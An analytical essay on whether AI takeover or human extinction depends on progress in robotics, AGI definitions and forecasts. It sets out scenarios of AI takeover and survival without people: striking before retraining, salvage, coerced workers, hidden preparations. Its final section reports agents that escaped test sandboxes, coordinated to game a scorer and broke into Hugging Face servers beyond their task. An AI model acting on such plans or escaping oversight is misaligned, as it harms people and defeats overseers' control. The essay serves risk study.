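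He put more weight on repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If factories make $r$ robots a year and each one works for $L$ years, the fleet levels off at

$$N = rL.$$

Factories making ten million robots a year could sustain a fleet of 100 million if each robot lasted ten years. If each robot's elbow motor wore out after a week and nobody could repair it, the same factories could sustain fewer than 200,000.

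Lee and Cotra disagree less about how fast robot production could grow than their forecasts suggest. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra suggested extrapolating once production is clearly doubling each year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, annual doubling would produce a total of 100 million in a little over 13 years and a billion in about 17. Both figures are within Lee's range, and he accepts that manufacturing is fairly predictable once it gets going. They disagree mostly about whether this growth has started. Cotra thinks today's humanoids may be the beginning of the trend, while Lee thinks the robot that would begin it doesn't exist yet.

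By the same arithmetic, ten years of doubling would yield only about 10 million robots, which is awkward for Cotra's forecast. For it to come true through humanoids, production would have to grow faster, or the AIs would have to manage with a smaller fleet, perhaps by relying on more specialised machines.

Lee also argues that automating a whole job may not be profitable. For most jobs, a specialised robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person carries the parts to it. Businesses may therefore automate 95 to 99% of a job and keep paying someone to do the rest. An economy like that could be enormously productive and still stop working without people. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the leftover tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Whether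 robots will pick up physical skills in the same way is an open question, and an important one, because an AI could not be self-sufficient if the last 1% of the work still needed people.

To outlast humanity, an AI might also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replied that companies might train AI on this knowledge before any catastrophe, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra also suggested that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

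Lee wasn't sure that automating chip factories would be profitable. He said a chip factory has probably automated its routine work already and would save only some wages by automating the rest. Cotra and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that the gain would come from building many more factories, since the existing ones can't keep up with demand for AI chips and people with the right training are scarce. That seems a good reason to expect heavy investment in automating chipmaking, but a weaker one to expect it in the thousands of industries that supply chipmakers with solvents, pumps and filters.

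Cotra and Lee both based their forecasts on judgement rather than a model. Cotra's recent mistakes about AI have been underestimates. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that on 5 March she published "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", about predictions she had made in January. This gives some support to her view of how fast AI software will improve. Lee's evidence is about motors, margins and permits, and faster progress in software doesn't directly answer it.

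### How many people would the AI need?

Long before robots can do everything, an AI might run an economy by telling people what to do. Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI giving them instructions. The AI would supply the expertise, so it wouldn't need trained chip engineers. Lee agreed that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people at a reasonable cost, if people went along with it, which he hoped they wouldn't.

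Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might do nearly all the physical work, leaving odd jobs for a few thousand people. Lee thought it would take far more people, though he wasn't sure whether the total would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He argued that people would have to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and log forests, and that a few thousand people living in one place couldn't do jobs spread across the world. A mine in Chile, for example, would need someone there to do whatever the robots couldn't.

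Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole production system, work out how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time. She thinks it matters a great deal whether the AIs need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because once they need only thousands or hundreds, an AI might be able to rely on a small group who were coerced or chose to side with it.

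If an AI paid each of its human workers a million dollars a year, 10 million workers would cost $10 trillion a year, more than any AI could spend unnoticed. A group of 1,000 would cost $1 billion, which some companies already earn in a week. The smaller group would also be much easier to watch, house and feed after a disaster. But each worker would be harder to replace, so a handful who changed their minds could bring the system down.

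The number of people AI still needs is a better milestone than the quality of robots, because it reflects everything that reduces AI's dependence on people, including specialised machines, better organisation and simpler supply chains. A robot that clears tables well might barely change that number. But nobody has mapped this dependence, so the figure of tens of millions is only an informed guess.

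### Ways around the dependence

The argument so far depends on three assumptions that could each be false: that the AI wants to survive, that it knows what it needs, and that only people or robots can provide it.

An AI may not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. This is fair for an AI acting for itself, but it doesn't cover an AI that obeys people who want everyone dead, as the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo apparently did. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people choose murder-suicide and says this possibility still deserves attention.

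An AI like that could kill a vast number of people, but it would struggle to kill everyone. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer, describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening. The team concluded that an AI would have to be able to keep operating without human support, because full extinction would require further action after society had begun to collapse. So even an AI that is indifferent to its own survival would need something to do its physical work for a while.

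An AI that released extremely powerful greenhouse gases might have less to do afterwards. Vermeer's team found that a few hundred million tonnes would make the planet uninhabitable. The gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so the warming would continue even if the AI shut down. But the AI would first have to get that much produced without international monitors noticing, and the team made no exception for this route when it listed what an AI would need.

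An AI might also kill the operators of power stations because it wrongly believed it could run them itself, and then fail soon afterwards. An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI understands that dependence. An AI trained on documents would be likely to overlook knowledge that engineers never wrote down, so the stronger Lee's point about tacit knowledge is, the more likely this mistake becomes.

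The AI might also kill everyone knowing that it may not survive alone. AI Impacts thinks that doing so before testing its ability to survive would be an unacceptable risk for an AI with long-term goals. But waiting is also risky, because people might retrain the AI or a rival might overtake it. The AI does better by striking now whenever its chance of surviving afterwards is higher than its chance of surviving with its goals intact if it waits. A 10% chance would be good enough if the alternative were 5%.

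Salvage is the usual suggestion for how $p$ could be as high as 10% without a robot workforce. Suppose everyone has died and the grid has failed, but one capable AI still runs on a solar-powered computer and controls a couple of robots. Its robots collect chips from abandoned data centres and panels from roofs, and build more robots out of car parts. With nobody left to interfere, the AI could spend centuries relearning how to make chips, using slow and simple methods that no company would pay for.

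In this scenario, the supply of chips might last longer than the usual lifetime of a chip suggests. If the AI needed only 1% of the chips that people left behind at a time, and each lasted five years in use, the stock could keep it running for 500 years, provided the spare chips survived in storage.

The supply-chain reply is that everything else would wear out sooner. A robot contains motors, bearings, batteries and sensors that come from different factories, and those factories rely on the products of others. Robots that have to build from scrap will probably produce worse robots than themselves. Suppose each original robot builds two working copies before it breaks down, and each later generation builds 20% fewer copies per robot than the one before. The fleet would grow to about four times its original size by the fourth generation and then shrink. To escape the decline, the AI would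 have to start manufacturing good parts while it still had enough robots to do so.

Nobody knows whether an AI could outlast humanity by salvaging what people left behind. The possibility weakens the claim that an AI would need hundreds of millions of robots before killing everyone, since a few thousand in the right places, with their own power supply, might be enough to begin with. But salvage would still require some competent robots, so progress in robotics still limits this route. The more carefully an AI prepared, the more its preparations would resemble an early version of self-sufficiency.

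AI Impacts thinks people would spot an AI's preparations to outlast humanity, because an AI running a chip factory is much easier to notice than an AI lying about its goals. People would certainly notice the factory, but they might welcome it. An investor who had asked for an automated chip plant would see a successful test of the machinery and have no reason to suspect that the AI was preparing to survive without people.

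An AI might also replace robots with biology. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that something tiny can reproduce within hours from common materials, but not that it can run a data centre. Lee thinks this might take a radically new kind of technology and decades of work, but he doesn't rule it out. If it is possible, the state of robot hands is almost no guide to when it will arrive. The idea has very little evidence behind it so far, and it depends mainly on how quickly an AI much cleverer than people could invent new technology.

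### Control first, robots later

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

AI Impacts objects that an AI would have to get everyone with the relevant skills to cooperate, which would be much harder than persuading a small group of its own choosing. That would be true if each worker had to take the AI's side. But people who maintain power lines usually go to work because they are paid and their own families need power, without asking who ultimately benefits from the electricity. If an AI gained control of the companies and governments that give the orders, most of the workforce might carry on much as before.

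Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI could manipulate people into building power stations for it. They recommend teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as we already do against scam emails. These measures could help against deception, but they wouldn't stop an AI from honestly paying people for ordinary work.

A better argument that robots matter is that as long as AI needs tens of millions of workers, they can stop it by going on strike. An AI in that position would have less power than one with its own robots, and might have to bargain. How much this protects people depends on whether they could carry out a strike. Cutting off the data centres might also cut off hospitals and water pumps. Workers in many countries would have to recognise the danger and act together, against an AI that could watch their messages and reward anyone who stayed at work.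 The threat of a strike gives people some leverage, but it seems a poor substitute for keeping control of AI in the first place.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to become much better at before humanity could lose control, and the list does not include robots. AI would need to plan over long periods without help, hide its actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist attempts to shut it down.

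Once an AI was in control, it could have people build the robots. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes this reply to Vermeer's team, adding that the AI could carry out its plans later because it would probably keep control. Yudkowsky also considers a gradual path to extinction alongside a sudden one. On the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, *Why did you pick this setup?* includes a version where life goes on fairly well until the world passes a point at which AIs that worked together could cut people "out of the loop". The AIs in that version wait until they no longer need people, as the dependence argument predicts, but people still die.

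Humanity might survive an AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author describes as low-effort and very speculative, estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and that humanity would go extinct about 25% of the time. Most of that 25% comes from industrial expansion after the takeover, since AIs that covered the planet with factories could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. Killing during the takeover itself accounts for only about five percentage points. The author thinks AIs might spare people because doing so would probably delay them by less than a month. A reader who commented on the estimate put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about human survival at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

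The exact numbers shouldn't be relied on much, but they are useful for separating takeover from extinction. On this account, extinction mostly depends on a huge robotic economy, while the takeover that makes it possible happens earlier and may not need robots.

### How fast could robots follow?

It therefore matters how much time would pass between very capable AI and abundant robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to estimate this. It predicts that physical work will speed up in three stages, starting later and more slowly than research and other thinking work.

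In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Forethought estimates that better individual performance would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and an influx of office workers into manual jobs would double it again, for a combined factor of 12, which it rounds to 10. Only the first two effects raise output per worker, by about six times. If today's AI population needed 30 million people, AI direction alone might cut that to 5 million, which is still 5,000 times the 1,000 that Cotra asked about.

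In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots. The note estimates how quickly they would multiply using figures from American manufacturers, which produce goods each year worth roughly half of their physical capital. If all of this output went into more factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Good management by AI could shorten that to around a year or less.

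The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that matched the best human workers and worked day and night might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to one to two years because building new factories quickly is expensive, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would do the design and management cheaply.

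The third stage consists of very small machines that copy themselves much faster. Based on how quickly fruit flies and rats breed, the note suggests that robots might eventually double in number in days or weeks. This is the most speculative part, since no one has built anything like it.

The difference between these speeds is large. Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 million takes ten doublings. The most recent doubling in the world's robots, of all kinds, took six years, and at that pace it would take 60 years. At one doubling a year it would take ten. Forethought also expects robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, so that growth itself would speed up. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the time would be

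$$3(1) + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 5.4 \text{ years}.$$

Lee's median would look cautious under the second and third assumptions, but the note doesn't refute him, because its estimates start from robots that can already do every physical task as well as a person, and he doubts that such robots are coming soon. The calculation about humanoids also doesn't account for robots that break after a week. If Lee is right about repair, the starting point is further away and each doubling takes longer.

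Even so, the note shows why the recent pace of robotics is a weak guide to its pace once AI does most of the engineering. Someone who predicts 50 years of safety from today's clumsy humanoids is assuming that AI won't take over that work in the meantime. Forethought's estimates suggest that the interval could be a matter of years, which is still much longer than it takes to copy software.

### Which catastrophes have to wait?

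Robotics constrains extinction more than it constrains other outcomes. An AI that wanted to outlast humanity, and understood what that would take, would have to wait until robots or an equivalent could keep it running. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would still find it very hard to reach the last people without robots or an equivalent. The exceptions are an AI that badly misjudges its own abilities, salvage from a small number of robots, and self-copying biological machines. None of these looks likely with today's technology, though the first two become easier as more robots enter service.

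AI could cause mass casualties before robots can replace human workers. Terrorists who use AI don't need to keep chip factories open, and the death of a hundred million people would leave most of the world's workforce alive. A failed takeover attempt could also kill a great many people, whatever the AI had intended to do afterwards.

People could lose control to an AI that still depended on their work. Robots would make the AI's hold on power more secure, because people could no longer threaten to stop working. Suppose control is lost in year $C$ and AI becomes self-sufficient in a later year $M$. Between $C$ and $M$, people would still be alive but would have little power to prevent their extinction. The time available for preventing it would therefore run out at around $C$, and slow progress in robotics would have delayed only $M$.

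## How far does the definition of AGI move the date?

If forecasters define AGI to include physical skill, anyone who expects danger to begin with AGI is using a date that depends partly on progress in robotics. How far this moves the date depends on the definition, and the shift matters only if AI won't become dangerous before AGI.

### Which definitions require physical skill?

The term "AGI" originally covered physical work. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "levels of AGI", traces it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant AI that could replace human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. The computer scientist Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which doesn't require a body.

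Morris and colleagues compare nine definitions of AGI and find that most cover only cognitive tasks. One exception is cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's list of five tests, which includes working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. In their own scheme, a "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Exceptional AGI" matches the top 1%. They think physical skill makes a system more general, but they don't require it. They also allow that an AI might need a body to learn some things about the world. If so, slow progress in robotics would be evidence about how close AGI is, even under a definition that covers only cognitive tasks.

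OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", without specifying whether physical work counts. If it does, whether AGI needs robots depends on how much of the economy is physical. Suppose desk work made up 60% of the value of all work. An AI that beat people at five-sixths of it would outperform them at half of all work, and could pass the threshold without doing any physical work. If desk work made up only 40%, AGI would need robots. Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it didn't have robots in mind. The company now gives the term less weight. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes its new principles as more concerned with the present than the 2018 charter was.

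Recent attempts to make AGI measurable also concentrate on cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and touch so that poor sensors or actuators don't count against an AI's cognitive ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It lists motor control as one entry under the faculty for producing outputs, next to computer control, and distinguishes carrying out an action well from choosing the right one. Researchers who want a general-purpose robot use a separate term for it, as *Physical AI* (2026) does with "physical AGI".

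Not every definition of AGI requires human-level physical skill, but some forecasts, including one of the most widely cited, use a definition that includes a physical test.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, has one question about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive and another about the first "general" AI. On 26 October 2026 the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Only general AI has to pass a robotics test, but that requirement may not explain the whole gap of about three years.

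The criteria show why that doesn't follow. Those for weakly general AI come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the question's earlier title, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces those for general AI:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | A Turing test of the sort that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
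| **Knowledge and reasoning** | 90% on a test of common sense about sentences; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | An average of 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
| **Programming** | None | 90% of interview-level problems right at the first attempt |
| **Action** | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from instructions written for people |

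In both cases a single system has to pass all the tests and be able to do things like explain its reasoning.

General AI has to pass a tougher conversation test and a programming test as well as build a car. Metaculus has dropped its requirement of at least 75% in every exam subject, but *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, still includes it.

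The robotics test is easier than it sounds. The AI can use whatever actuators suit the job and needs to build the model only once, so a laboratory could pass with an expensive, unreliable machine.

Even a robotics test no harder than the others would delay the date, because the AI has to pass all of them. Suppose forecasters gave the conversation test a 70% chance of being passed by November 2030, gave the robotics test the same chance, and took the rest for granted. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be

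$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49,$$

which puts the median at about November 2030. Removing the robotics test would bring the date forward, but so would removing the conversation test. The published medians can't tell us how much of the delay comes from either.

The gap has also shrunk quickly. In October 2025 the page for the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), showed medians of October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, a gap of five years and eight months. In July 2026 Metaculus's medians were August 2028 and October 2032, just over four years apart. By late October 2026 the gap was three years and two months, and the median for general AI had moved forward almost two years in three months. Forecasters may have changed their minds about robots, the other tests, or both.

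On 26 October, forecasters also, oddly, gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had already arrived by 23 September. This could make sense, because the question counts the date a qualifying system became public, even if the judges decide later that it qualified. Some forecasters may believe that an existing AI could pass the tests but that nobody has run them. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

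80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts, calls Metaculus's definition of general AI both too strict and too loose. The definition includes a robotics test, which could push the AGI date past the arrival of AI that can do remote jobs or help with scientific research. But it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so an AI could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

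The forecasts in the review also vary with who made them and when. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 another group, which followed AI more closely, gave about the same chance by 2029. According to 80,000 Hours, both groups used the same definition as Metaculus, so the definition doesn't explain the 19-year difference. The first group answered before ChatGPT came out, so much of the difference may reflect news about AI rather than different judgement.

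### Late dates without robots

A definition of AGI that leaves out physical skill can still produce a late date, which suggests that physical skill is not the main reason for late dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts when an AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert expected this in 2050, about 20 years after Metaculus's date for an AI that builds model cars.

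Even the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating between them gives a date of around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

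The date is late partly because the definition is demanding. A single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay AGI. The AI also has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and the date is when most of the panel would agree that it exists. The panel may also be more cautious than Metaculus's volunteers, whom 80,000 Hours describes as unusually interested in AI. The survey ran in April and May 2026, so the experts couldn't take account of the summer's progress.

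An October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers got very different dates depending on how it worded the milestone. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

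| Milestone | Physical work? | Median date | When forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | One assembly task | November 2030 | October 2026 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Yes, every task | 2047 | October 2023 |
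| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | Yes, every occupation | 2116 | October 2023 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Full automation as AI Impacts defines it should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Both definitions cover physical work, so a difference in whether they require robotics doesn't explain the 69-year gap.

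80,000 Hours suggests that respondents might have been thinking of jobs that people may want a human to do, such as the priesthood, or might not have thought carefully. Perhaps "occupation" also brings plumbers and nurses to mind more readily than "task" does. The change of wording made the date 69 years later, though it should have left it the same or made it earlier. The researchers' record is another reason for caution, because in 2022 they thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

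The difference between two rows of the table doesn't isolate the effect of including physical work in the definition, because the forecasters, survey dates and other criteria also differ. To measure that effect, a survey would have to randomly split one group of forecasters and give each half a different definition, identical except for whether it includes physical work.

### Does danger wait for AGI?

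Suppose we did know exactly how far robots delay AGI. This would tell us how far they delay a catastrophe only if the catastrophe had to wait for AGI. Most definitions work like a checklist. If $A$ is the set of required skills and $T_j$ is the date when AI acquires skill $j$, then

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \max_{j \in A} T_j.$$

Adding a skill to the definition of AGI can only leave the date of AGI unchanged or make it later. If the definition includes every skill a dangerous plan requires, AI will have those skills by the time it reaches AGI, and possibly much earlier. Requiring AGI to be able to assemble a model Ferrari delays AGI, but it doesn't change when AI will be able to break into a power company's network.

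The Forecasting Research Institute's definition has several gaps of this kind. An AI that was better than anyone at hacking would not count as AGI if it were a mediocre architect. Nor would an AI that cost ten times as much as a human hacker, though a hostile government might pay that much. An AI that a company kept for its own use would not count either, because nobody could buy it. The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, two decades before their median date for AGI.

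Danger could also come after AGI. An AI can pass a checklist without having a harmful goal or access to anything important, and one that can do "most" cognitive tasks may still be unable to do those that a particular attack needs. Metaculus's forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. That figure may be unreliable, because only 168 people contributed to it and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. But the forecasters clearly don't treat the date AGI arrives as the date of extinction.

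Morris and colleagues link different risks to different levels of AGI instead of setting a single threshold. Below "Expert AGI", which matches the top 10% of skilled adults, they expect harm to come mainly from people misusing AI. They expect worries about extinction to arise mostly above that level. They also warn that the order in which an AI gains skills could matter, for example if it became very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning. These are judgements, not findings, but they fit the distinction between a terrorist's tool and an AI that escapes control.

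A skeptic can reply that danger requires more breadth than a short list of dangerous skills suggests. An AI trying to take control would meet problems that nobody had listed in advance, such as a suspicious accountant, a contractor who quits, or a rival AI. It would have to combine skills and recover from setbacks, and one serious weakness might make the plan fail. Burnell and colleagues give this some support by hypothesising that a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. For instance, a system that can't plan would struggle with long tasks, and one with little social understanding would struggle with complicated social situations. They add that researchers still need to test how weaknesses in particular faculties affect real-world performance.

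The strength of this reply depends on who chooses the problems. An AI can pick a plan that suits its strengths and pay people to do the rest. Its opponents, once they know about it, can look for the tasks it does worst and force it to deal with them. Breadth of ability therefore matters most in a long struggle against people trying to keep control, and much less when terrorists want help with one technical problem.

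The skeptic treats general competence as what makes AI dangerous, and that competence is mostly cognitive. People who lose the use of their hands don't become worse at reading others or revising a plan. So even if the skeptic is right, this is a reason to wait for broad cognitive competence, not to add a robotics test. Someone who accepts Yann LeCun's view that generality is a confused idea can't make the skeptic's argument, because it depends on that idea.

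### The point of no return

A similar dispute about economic growth suggests a better date to forecast. In 2020 many people who studied AI's future defined the important milestones by growth. Ajeya Cotra, for example, thought of "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if everyone who could profit from it used it. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) that AI might take over before growth accelerated at all.

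His alternative was the point of no return, the date after which people can no longer do much to change how things turn out. It could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thought before was more likely. Growth figures rise only once millions of businesses have bought AI and reorganised their work around it. Long before that, an AI company could use its own systems to build better ones, and an AI could break into computers or win over officials without first raising anyone's output.

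The point of no return can also come before the takeover itself, as Kokotajlo points out in another post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. For example, an AI might secretly copy itself to thousands of computers a year before it takes control of anything important. If nobody could find all the copies, it might already be too late to prevent the takeover, even though people would still be going to work as usual.

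The same argument applies to AGI. An AGI forecast helps someone prevent a catastrophe only if the point of no return doesn't come first, and nothing in the definitions guarantees this. Metaculus's median forecast is 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive around January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI", which requires the ability to assemble a model Ferrari. Adding medians like this isn't strictly valid, though, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence.

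Growth could lag even further behind. Metaculus's median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is about 7.4% a year, from only 35 forecasters. Cotra's 2020 milestone is a tenfold acceleration, which would mean growth of about 30% a year, up from about 3% now. If these forecasters are right, someone using her milestone might see no sign of transformative AI several years after AGI, although her definition assumes that AI is used more widely than it may actually be.

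The point of no return is hard to observe. Metaculus can check whether a robot has built a model car, but nobody may be able to tell at the time that the last good chance to prevent a disaster has passed. Historians still argue about when the First World War became unavoidable. Cotra's self-sufficient AI is easier to define, but it could arrive too late to serve as a warning, after people had already lost control.

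People can plan around a point of no return even if they can't recognize it when it happens. If it might come as early as 2030, and safeguards take three years to develop and put into use, the work has to start by 2027. A forecast of AGI in 2050 doesn't change that deadline unless it comes with a reason to think nothing irreversible could happen first.

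## How have skeptics answered the claim that digital skill is enough?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used no robots, and according to OpenAI, no human directed them to break in. People who think AI can't be dangerous without robots, world models or AGI have had to explain this incident, and their explanations differ widely.

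### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published its account in August as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had given each agent a hacking problem to solve in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the agent off the internet and apart from the other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck on these problems found ways out of their isolation, began exchanging messages, and looked for ways to cheat. They eventually took control of some of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of its private data, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

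Two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Those 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, though many of the others may never have come across the messages.

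OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and that it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

### LeCun's answer: leaky sandboxes

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about incidents like this. He told Forlini that they were "totally preventable", that the sandboxes were badly designed, and that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said.

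He has good evidence for his criticism of the sandboxes. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating, so they closed only the route they knew about. Within days the agents had found another. Better engineering might well have prevented the attack.

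The claim that the agents did what they were asked is harder to accept. OpenAI says their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Before acting, one agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task.

LeCun might mean that the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI's findings partly support this. Elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and the training then reinforced it. But some of what the agents did doesn't fit this explanation. Some ran experiments to help other agents, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. And the attack could not have raised any agent's score, because OpenAI's scorer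 did not make the check that the agents were trying to fool.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's own conclusion that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intended. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. That is fair, since software can pursue the wrong goal without rebelling against anyone, but the choice of word doesn't change the damage to Hugging Face.

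LeCun's answer also doesn't fit well with his argument about world models. He argues that today's AI cannot plan well enough in unfamiliar situations to be dangerous, but when he blames the sandboxes, he assumes that AI is capable enough to need good ones. A flaw in a sandbox can explain how an AI got out without showing that the AI is harmless.

LeCun can consistently hold both views, since an AI might be good enough to break into a company and still be far from able to threaten humanity. Two weeks before the interview appeared, he was still arguing that only AI above human level could do what Dario Amodei fears. So he has added the engineering argument without withdrawing the old one. But his theory of world models doesn't explain what happened at Hugging Face. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, quotes him describing world models as AI for the physical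 world, which has nothing to do with language. If so, the agents did considerable harm without a world model.

The attack gives LeCun some support. The agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, sometimes got in each other's way, and spent days on a break-in that gained them nothing. They also seem to have met little resistance from OpenAI, whose monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after they got into Hugging Face's servers. The incident therefore barely tested the kind of plan for which his argument is most convincing, one that has to succeed while people are fighting back.

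The agents divided up the work, passed on what they learned, and found a new route when OpenAI closed the old one. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2024 remark that AI systems were only regurgitating what they had absorbed in training.

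The incident was preventable, but that is not very reassuring either. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blames OpenAI's management, as LeCun does, but draws the opposite conclusion. Bessent infers that AI companies should answer for what their agents do, while LeCun infers that there is nothing to fear. Forlini mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who also thinks the companies are bad at security and gives this as one of the main reasons AI may cause "great harm to the world".

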